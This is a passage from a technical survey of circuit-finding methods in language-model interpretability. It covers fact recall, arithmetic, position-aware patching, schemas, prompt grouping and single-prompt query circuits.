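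In their own data, different relations used partly different layers. Some broad relations, such as a place's continent, needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. But the ranking differed between the two models and between main and alternative paths, so it is weak evidence about relations in general.

Rewording a prompt should not change which stored fact the model needs, though it may change how the model retrieves it. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, except that in Llama, paths ended in later layers when the entity came first. They had few entity-first prompts.

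Knowledge editing gives a more direct test. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at once with a method that adjusts MLP weights. They computed each edit from one prompt and tested it on paraphrases. In LLaDA, the edits carried over much better than fine-tuning did. When an edit works on a paraphrase, the model must also be using the output of the changed weights for the new wording. That is good evidence that both wordings rely on the same stored content, but the routing may still differ.

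Successfully editing a fact at one location doesn't show that the fact was stored there. In Park and Jo's tests, edits worked across a broad range of layers, which overlapped with the site found by causal tracing but didn't match it exactly. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds wherever it interrupts a necessary step, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

The Dallas and Oakland prompts could have identical circuits at the level of whole MLP layers but share few active features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar gap between component overlap and neuron overlap in its own tasks. For fact recall, high edge overlap is therefore better evidence of shared routing than of shared content.

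### Greater-than, arithmetic and conflicting facts

Some tasks require both information from the prompt and stored knowledge. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* that attention heads bring the starting year to the last token. At that token, MLP neurons supply the knowledge of which numbers are larger, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

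*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traced this task again with a transcoder. Goodfire selected features using only the 1711 prompt, then tested them on other starting years. One of the most influential features promoted roughly the same large numbers whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. The transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, so its features describe the model only roughly.

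If the model covers the range of years with many such partial rules, a small change in the year would replace a few of them and a large change would replace more. This would explain why the single-prompt circuits for this task, described earlier, changed gradually with the tens digit instead of forming clusters. The routing could still be the same for every year.

Arithmetic seems to work similarly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe it as a "bag of heuristics". They found a sparse set of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit it. For "34 + 52 =", one neuron might promote every number from 80 to 89 and another every number that ends in 6. Neither neuron computes the sum, but 86 is the only number that both promote.

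On this account, rewording an addition problem should have little effect on the circuit, because the same numbers activate the same neurons. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests on addition mostly support this prediction. Changing the numbers, however, should change many of the active neurons.

Copying and recall can also compete. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the iPhone was developed by Google, and then the start of the same sentence again. A model answers "Google" if it copies and "Apple" if it recalls the fact. GPT-2 small nearly always copied. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from two late heads to the false answer, the share of factual answers rose from about 4% to 50%.

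More attention to "Google" from heads 10.7 and 11.10 helps "Apple" because these are the Negative Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit. They weaken the copied answer, "Google", which makes the recalled one, "Apple", more likely. Stored knowledge supplies one of the two candidates, but attention strongly affects which one the model outputs.

### How attention and MLP layers depend on each other

Part of a fact may be stored in an attention head's weights as well as in MLP layers, because the head's value and output matrices can turn a general representation of the subject into one specific attribute. The heads in Chughtai and colleagues' work that promote attributes of the subject do this. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) finds that recalling facts learned in fine-tuning uses both task-specific attention mechanisms and an extraction step in the MLP layers just before the prediction.

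MLP layers also help determine where heads attend. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads that pick an option attend to the one with a "correct answer" feature. Some part of the model has to use stored knowledge of history to place that feature on 1945, even though the model's last step is to copy a letter from the prompt. If the stored knowledge were wrong, the attention pattern would change. Even in IOI, Franco and colleagues found that MLP layers sent signals to attention heads.

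Whole tasks therefore can't be divided cleanly into attention tasks and MLP tasks. It is more precise to compare two prompts with different answers and find which parts of the model account for the difference in answers. Those parts can vary within one task. If an IOI prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the heads have to attend to a different token. If "Anna" replaces "Mary" throughout, the heads can keep the same attention pattern and copy a different name.

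### A two-way swap test

An experiment could measure this by moving attention patterns and MLP outputs separately between two prompts. The prompts should have the same layout but different answers, like those about Dallas and Oakland.

1. Run both prompts and store their attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Run B with the attention patterns from A, matched by position. Let everything else recompute.
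3. Run B with the MLP outputs from A, but freeze B's own attention patterns. Swap a range of layers at once, because several layers usually contribute.
4. Repeat step 3 without freezing attention. A larger effect than before would mean that the MLP outputs also work by changing where heads attend.

The pattern-transplant test earlier matched tokens by role to find out whether two prompts can share a pattern. Here it should match them by position, to test whether transplanting A's pattern also makes the model give A's answer.

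Let m be the logit of A's answer minus the logit of B's. The share of the difference that a swap carries over is

s = (m(swap) − m(B)) / (m(A) − m(B))

Suppose "Austin" minus "Sacramento" is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If swapping the MLP outputs raises the Oakland value to 2, then s = 6/8, or 0.75. If swapping the attention patterns raises it only to −3.6, then s = 0.4/8, or 0.05.

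The entries below are predictions from the studies in this section and the earlier ones, not results.

| Difference between A and B | Attention from A | MLP from A, attention frozen | MLP from A, attention free |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: the other name is repeated | high | low | low to moderate |
| IOI: "Mary" becomes "Anna" | low | low without the first layer | low without the first layer |
| Capital: Dallas becomes Oakland | low | high | high |
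| Same country, capital or currency | low | high | high |
| Greater-than: 1711 becomes 1761 | low | high | high |
| Multiple choice: the right option moves | high | low | high |

In the row where "Mary" becomes "Anna", neither swap should have much effect, because the prompts differ in the word that the heads copy. The first MLP layer is an exception, since it processes each token's identity before any late head copies it. For greater-than, which has many right answers, m would compare the years that only A allows with the years that both prompts allow.

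The last row would be the most informative about how attention and MLP layers interact. If the MLP swap works only when attention is allowed to change, stored knowledge affects the answer by directing attention.

A low score for the MLP swap could also have other causes. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues describe suggest that a model may recover B's fact in layers outside the swapped range, and B's embeddings remain in the residual stream throughout. Repeating the swap over wider ranges of layers would show whether the score keeps rising. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules would be a good control because the right result for each rule is already known.

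## Methods for finding circuits on prompts without a shared template

Without a shared template, researchers can't simply average over prompts position by position. Instead, they ignore positions, replace positions with roles, sort the prompts into more uniform groups, or explain one prompt at a time. Most of these methods also need activations to patch in, and free text rarely comes with a matched counterfactual prompt to supply them.

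### Summing over positions

The simplest method ignores where in the prompt a component acts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it for circuits whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and layers. On templatic data, they treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes and average each node's effect over the prompts. On non-templatic data, they first remove the positions:

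1. Estimate the effect of each feature at every token of a prompt.
2. Add up these effects over the tokens, so that each feature has one score per prompt.
3. Average the scores over the prompts and keep the features above a threshold. Do the same for the connections.

Most automatic methods for heads and MLP layers also combine scores across positions. Summing the scores works for prompts of any length and adds almost no computation beyond the attribution itself, although training the autoencoders takes a lot of compute.

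Marks and colleagues used this method on short professional biographies, which share no template. They had trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The circuit they found had 67 features. They looked at what each feature responds to and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Position hardly matters here, because a feature for words associated with women is irrelevant to profession wherever it is active.

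Token positions matter a great deal if the question is how information moves. The invented head from the first section scores +2.0 for the indirect object and −1.6 for the first mention of the subject. These scores sum to +0.4 in both name orders, so a head with two strong effects looks nearly inactive. Summing also favours connections with small effects at many tokens. A connection that scores 0.2 at each of fourteen tokens totals 2.8 and outranks one that scores 2.0 at a single token.

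Haklay and colleagues measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. For the first, they ranked all connections twice, first letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions and then preventing this. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. As a control for sampling noise, they compared rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data, which differed by only 3.9%. For the second problem, they compared ranking connections by their total score over all positions with ranking them by their largest score at any one position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control.

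### Position-aware patching

Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each position, a method they call position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). Ordinary EAP describes connections from one component to another at the same position, but attention heads also connect different positions. PEAP therefore gives a head at position t three connections to each position it can read from, one each for the query, the key and the value.

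To score one of these connections, they replace a single vector, such as the key at an earlier token, with its counterfactual version. They recompute the head's output with this one change and multiply the difference by the gradient:

effect ≈ (z\*(h, t) − z(h, t)) · ∇M

Here z(h, t) is the output of head h at position t, z\*(h, t) is the recomputed output, and ∇M is the slope of the logit difference with respect to that output.

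Recomputing the output avoids one of the errors that come from using a single slope. Suppose a head gives the right name a score of 4 and three other tokens scores of 0, so the name gets a weight of 0.95. If the counterfactual key lowers the name's score to 0, its weight falls to 0.25, a drop of 0.70. The slope of the softmax at the original weight is about 0.05, so a linear estimate of the drop is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. PEAP uses the exact change in the head's output and approximates only what happens after it.

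Counting each position separately makes the graph much larger. For IOI prompts, it raises the number of connections in GPT-2 small from about 32,500 to an average of about 590,000. Llama-3-8B has about 26 million.

On the greater-than task, which has a single template, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits without positions. Part of this reduction comes from how connections are counted, since a circuit without positions counts each connection at all twelve tokens of the prompt, which alone could make it about ten times larger. The rest of the reduction suggests that most connections matter at only a few positions.

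### Labelling spans by role

PEAP still needs to know which positions in different prompts correspond. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. A span can have any number of tokens, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span for the event. The score of a connection between two spans is the sum of all the token-level scores between them, averaged over the prompts:

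g(e) = (1/|D|) × Σ Σ g(x, e′)

The outer sum runs over the prompts x in the dataset D, and the inner sum runs over the token-level connections e′ that belong to the span-level connection e. The researchers then build a circuit from these averages, treating each span as a single token.

This example applies the method to two IOI prompts of 14 and 17 tokens, using a schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote by hand. The numbers in brackets are token positions. The scores, which are invented, measure what one head at the final "to" copies from each span. In the long prompt, each of the four opening tokens scores 0.1.

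| Span | Short prompt | Score | Long prompt | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | When (1) | 0.1 | After the lunch, (1–4) | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Indirect object | Mary (2) | 2.0 | Mary (5) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Link | and (3) | 0 | and (6) | 0 | 0 |
| Subject, first mention | John (4) | −1.6 | John (7) | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Next word | went (5) | 0 | went (8) | 0 | 0 |
| Place | to the store, (6–9) | 0 | to the store. (9–12) | 0 | 0 |
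| Subject, second mention | John (10) | 0 | John (13) | 0 | 0 |
| Action | gave a drink (11–13) | 0 | gave a drink (14–16) | 0 | 0 |
| End | to (14) | 0 | to (17) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the circuit includes connections with scores above 1.0 or below −1.0. The schema correctly keeps the head's connections to the indirect object and to the first mention of the subject. Summing over positions gives 0.5 for the short prompt and 0.4 for the long one, and the average of 0.45 excludes the head. Averaging by position keeps only token 2, whose average score is (2.0 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.05, but this token is "Mary" in one prompt and "the" in the other.

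To test the circuit, the researchers translate its connections between spans back into connections between token positions for each prompt. The connection from the indirect object to the end runs from token 2 to token 14 in the short prompt and from token 5 to token 17 in the long one. They then patch every connection outside the circuit, as in the edge-level evaluation described earlier. A connection between longer spans becomes many token-level connections, so the circuit's size varies across prompts, and they report the average.

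The example also shows two problems that a schema doesn't solve. First, long spans can still accumulate small effects. The opening of the long prompt scores four times as high as the opening of the short one only because it has four times as many tokens. The second and more serious problem is that the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. In a BABA prompt, the subject comes before the indirect object, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat the two orders as separate datasets. They could have covered both orders by putting the two names in one span, but the head's scores of 2.0 and −1.6 would then add up to 0.4 again, which is the cancellation the schema was meant to prevent.

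### Having a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model. Haklay and colleagues automated the writing in four steps with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. Claude gets three groups of five prompts and proposes a schema for each group.
2. It sees all fifteen prompts with the three proposals and writes one combined schema.
3. It applies the schema to the sampled prompts. A program checks that the spans are in order and that every token belongs to exactly one span. After an error, Claude gets a description of what went wrong and tries again, up to three times. If it fails on 20% of the prompts or more, the process starts over.
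4. It applies the schema to the whole dataset, one prompt at a time. The researchers discard prompts with invalid labels and accept the run if at least 90% are valid.

A valid labelling can still be wrong, for example if it puts a name in the span for the action. The researchers kept such errors in the data because no program could find them. They used the runs with the highest validity out of three, and in those runs Claude's labels agreed with a person's on 81.5% to 100% of the spans, depending on the task and model. One of the other runs produced valid labels for only 48.1% of the prompts. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the required validity.

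A schema based only on the text may also miss distinctions that matter for the model under study. The researchers therefore gave Claude a mask that marks important tokens. They multiply each token's embedding by the gradient of the logit difference and take the size of the result. They then apply a softmax to these values and mark every token whose value exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. If the mask marks tokens with the same role in many prompts, Claude has to give that role its own span. For the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span without the mask, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does. The resulting circuits were more faithful at small sizes.

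Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly as the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matches the model's. On all their tasks, circuits based on schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions, and schemas written with the mask did about as well as human ones. For IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better, perhaps because the human schema was designed around GPT-2 small.

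Their hardest task was Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in which the model must decide whether a pronoun refers to, say, the doctor or the nurse. They kept only the prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped, wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer on these prompts, and larger ones returned to the wrong one. The effect was strongest in the circuits that distinguish positions. Components that favour the right answer probably enter the circuit at different sizes from those that favour the stereotype. Studying a circuit at only one size could therefore be misleading about why the model is biased.

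Even a well-chosen schema is a person's or another language model's description of the prompt. The model being studied can store information at a token whose role gives no hint of it, as with the head that connected "Ivory" to an "a" in a passage about Zambia. Like a template, a schema also lines up positions across prompts and averages over them without testing whether the model treats the prompts alike.

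### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues address that averaging directly. They group the prompts first and then look for a separate circuit in each group. Any search method can follow the grouping, which works like this:

1. Score every connection on each prompt with EAP-IG. This gives one vector per prompt, with an entry for each connection.
2. Turn the scores into ones and zeros. The smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total absolute score gets a 1, and the rest get a 0. Scores of 5, −3, 1.9, 0.06 and 0.04, for example, become 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.
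3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which places K centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

The method doesn't require aligned prompts or labels for individual prompts. It adds little computation because EAP-IG already scores prompts one at a time, but it has to store the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, a thousand vectors with about a million entries each would take about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

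In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits for the sequence completion groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random, every circuit was faithful to both tasks. Within IOI, the groups partly followed the variants, such as two people, three people or letters in place of names, but the circuits matched the variants less well. Two groups consisted of prompts with letters, but only one of their circuits was most faithful on such prompts.

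The more important test is whether the grouping separates variants of one task. Transfer failed in both directions for seven of the 136 pairs in the transfer test, and the grouping separated the two variants in all seven. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. Eleven of the 13 variants in these pairs each formed their own group. The other two, the prompts about the third and fourth objects in Qwen2.5-7B, were spread over several groups.

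The circuits from these groups gave less clear results. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided version of this pattern. Random splits produced a boundary in two pairs, compared with five for the method, but the sample is very small. On the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently show more structure than random splits. It therefore seems to find large differences between mechanisms, which a transfer test would also reveal, and to miss subtle ones.

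For comparisons within a task, Rai and colleagues set K to the number of variants because their automatic criterion for choosing K split the data too finely. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know how many variants it contains.

The scoring may also hide some differences. The vectors don't distinguish positions, so effects at different positions can cancel. Converting the effects to ones and zeros then removes their sign, so a connection that helps on one prompt and hurts on another gets a 1 for both. On the other hand, prompts may form separate groups because they use different words, even if the model processes them the same way. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses and test the circuits afterwards. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do with a group that no one can describe.

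Another assumption is that each prompt uses only one mechanism. Marks and colleagues earlier grouped ordinary text automatically, by the model's activations and gradients, and found circuits for thousands of groups. They examined two groups that each seemed to have a single mechanism, and both turned out to combine several. In one, the model continues numbered sequences, such as "A3" followed later by "A4". One feature detects the pattern and copies information from the "3", and a more general succession feature helps turn it into "4". Both features act on the same prompt, so no way of dividing the prompts could separate them. The same is true of entity binding in long lists, where the model combines three mechanisms to retrieve one item.

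### One prompt at a time

If a prompt isn't obviously similar to any others, a researcher can look for the circuit behind the model's answer to that prompt alone. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, do this for questions such as those in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. ACC++, described earlier, also traces single prompts, but it follows signals between attention heads, whereas query circuits consist of ordinary connections and include MLP layers.

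The usual faithfulness formula is unreliable on single questions. On one question about marketing, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right option 0.17 more probability than the average wrong option. On the counterfactual prompt, which left out the question, this difference rose to 0.39. A circuit with a difference of 0.09 got a faithfulness score (f) of 1.32. A score above 1 normally means the circuit favours the right answer more than the model does, but this circuit favours it less. Other scores for single questions ranged from −1.57 to 2.15.

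Wu and Barez instead use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), which measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1)

Here m(G) is the model's preference on the question, m(C) is the circuit's preference on the question, and m(G′) is the model's preference on the counterfactual. The formula equals 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). An f of 0.8 or 1.2 gives an NDF of 0.8, and any f below 0 or above 2 gives 0. The circuit in the marketing example has an NDF of 0.68.

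NDF is always between 0 and 1, so a few extreme questions can't dominate the average. But those questions are extreme because they make little difference to the model's preference, and a small deviation on them still produces a low score.

Attribution scores from one prompt are noisy, and a circuit built from them often fails on that same prompt. But Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit built from a paraphrase sometimes succeeds. They turned this into a method called best-of-N sampling:

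1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every connection separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections, or 1.3%, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits based on the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections, or 52%, to reach the same score. The claim that 1.3% of the connections recover about 60% of the model's performance on a question comes from this result. More precisely, the circuit's preference for the right answer differs from the model's by an average of 40% of the effect of removing the question, with deviations above 100% counted as 100%. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale rather than 0.

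The method also selects each circuit on the question it is supposed to explain, so one of the ten attempts may come close to the model's answer by luck. Wu and Barez checked this by taking the best of ten random circuits, which stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But adding random noise to the original scores, or replacing some of the chosen connections at random, also produced some small, faithful circuits on the astronomy questions. Paraphrases worked better than either, though part of their benefit probably comes from having more attempts.

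Averaging the scores over the question and its paraphrases did no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of connections that matter only for the original wording. If so, some of the connections that matter differ even between close paraphrases.

One comparison covered seven circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. One circuit came from a single prompt, five came from its "paraphrases", and one was averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts. The paraphrases were other IOI prompts from the dataset, not rewordings in the usual sense. Each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared in all seven. This is some evidence that the circuits share a core, though a large part of each one varies.

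There is also some evidence that NDF measures something useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small shows a strong gender bias, Wu and Barez switched off the gender-related features in the most faithful of ten circuits and, separately, in the least faithful. The bias fell by 0.81 logits with the most faithful circuit and by 0.23 with the least faithful.

Finding and testing one circuit took an average of 132 seconds with nine paraphrases, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG on the question alone. Patching each connection directly took about five hours for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 connections, 0.3% of the total, reached an NDF of only about 0.4. Each circuit explains one answer, so a researcher has to run a transfer test to learn whether it applies to another question.

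### Counterfactuals for free text

A free-text question has no fixed slot where one name can be swapped for another, so researchers have to choose what to change when they build the counterfactual prompt. That choice determines which behavior the circuit explains. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This highlights the connections that relate the question to the options. The *MIB* benchmark keeps the question and changes the option labels from letters to numbers, which Wu and Barez say mostly finds connections for matching labels. Researchers who compare two wordings therefore have to build both counterfactuals the same way, or the circuits may differ only because the counterfactuals do.

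A counterfactual can also fail, as it did for the marketing question. The model preferred the right option more strongly without the question than with it, perhaps because of a bias towards certain options. It is sensible to run the model on every counterfactual first and set aside the prompts on which its preference for the right option barely falls. A replacement question also rarely has the same number of tokens as the original, so it needs padding or some other alignment.

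Some tasks have too many reasonable counterfactuals. In the Winobias sentence "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", a researcher could change the pronoun, swap the professions or do both, and each change would isolate a different part of the computation. Haklay and colleagues avoided choosing by patching in averages over 16 prompts that cover all combinations of pronoun and stereotype. Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt and keeps what the prompts have in common. It works only if the prompts are similar enough for their common part to make sense.

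Ordinary text may have no counterfactual and no wrong answer to compare with the right one. In that case, Marks and colleagues set each feature to zero and measure how much less likely the actual next token becomes. Zero is a poor replacement for the output of a whole attention head, but a better one for a sparse feature, because most features are inactive on most text. It works less well for the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which makes up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations and is practically never zero. Without a counterfactual, the circuit will also include features that merely make the text fluent, because switching those off also makes the next token less likely.

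### Choosing a method

The methods can be combined, for instance by grouping the prompts first and then using a schema and a position-aware search for each group. The table matches the methods to the kinds of variation from the first section and to two kinds of free text.

| What varies between prompts | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content words of one token each | Position-aware patching without a schema | The average can still mix mechanisms |
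| Content words of different lengths | Position-aware patching with a schema | Long spans collect many small scores |
| Wording, with roles in the same order | One schema for all prompts | The labels may not match what the model tracks |
| Order of roles | One schema for each order, then a transfer test | Putting both roles in one span makes their scores cancel |
| Complexity, or an unknown mix of variants | Grouping before the search | Subtle differences look no clearer than in random splits |
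| Unrelated texts, if only the relevant features matter | Summing over positions | Opposite effects cancel |
| A single free-text question | Query circuit | The selected circuit may fit that one answer by luck |
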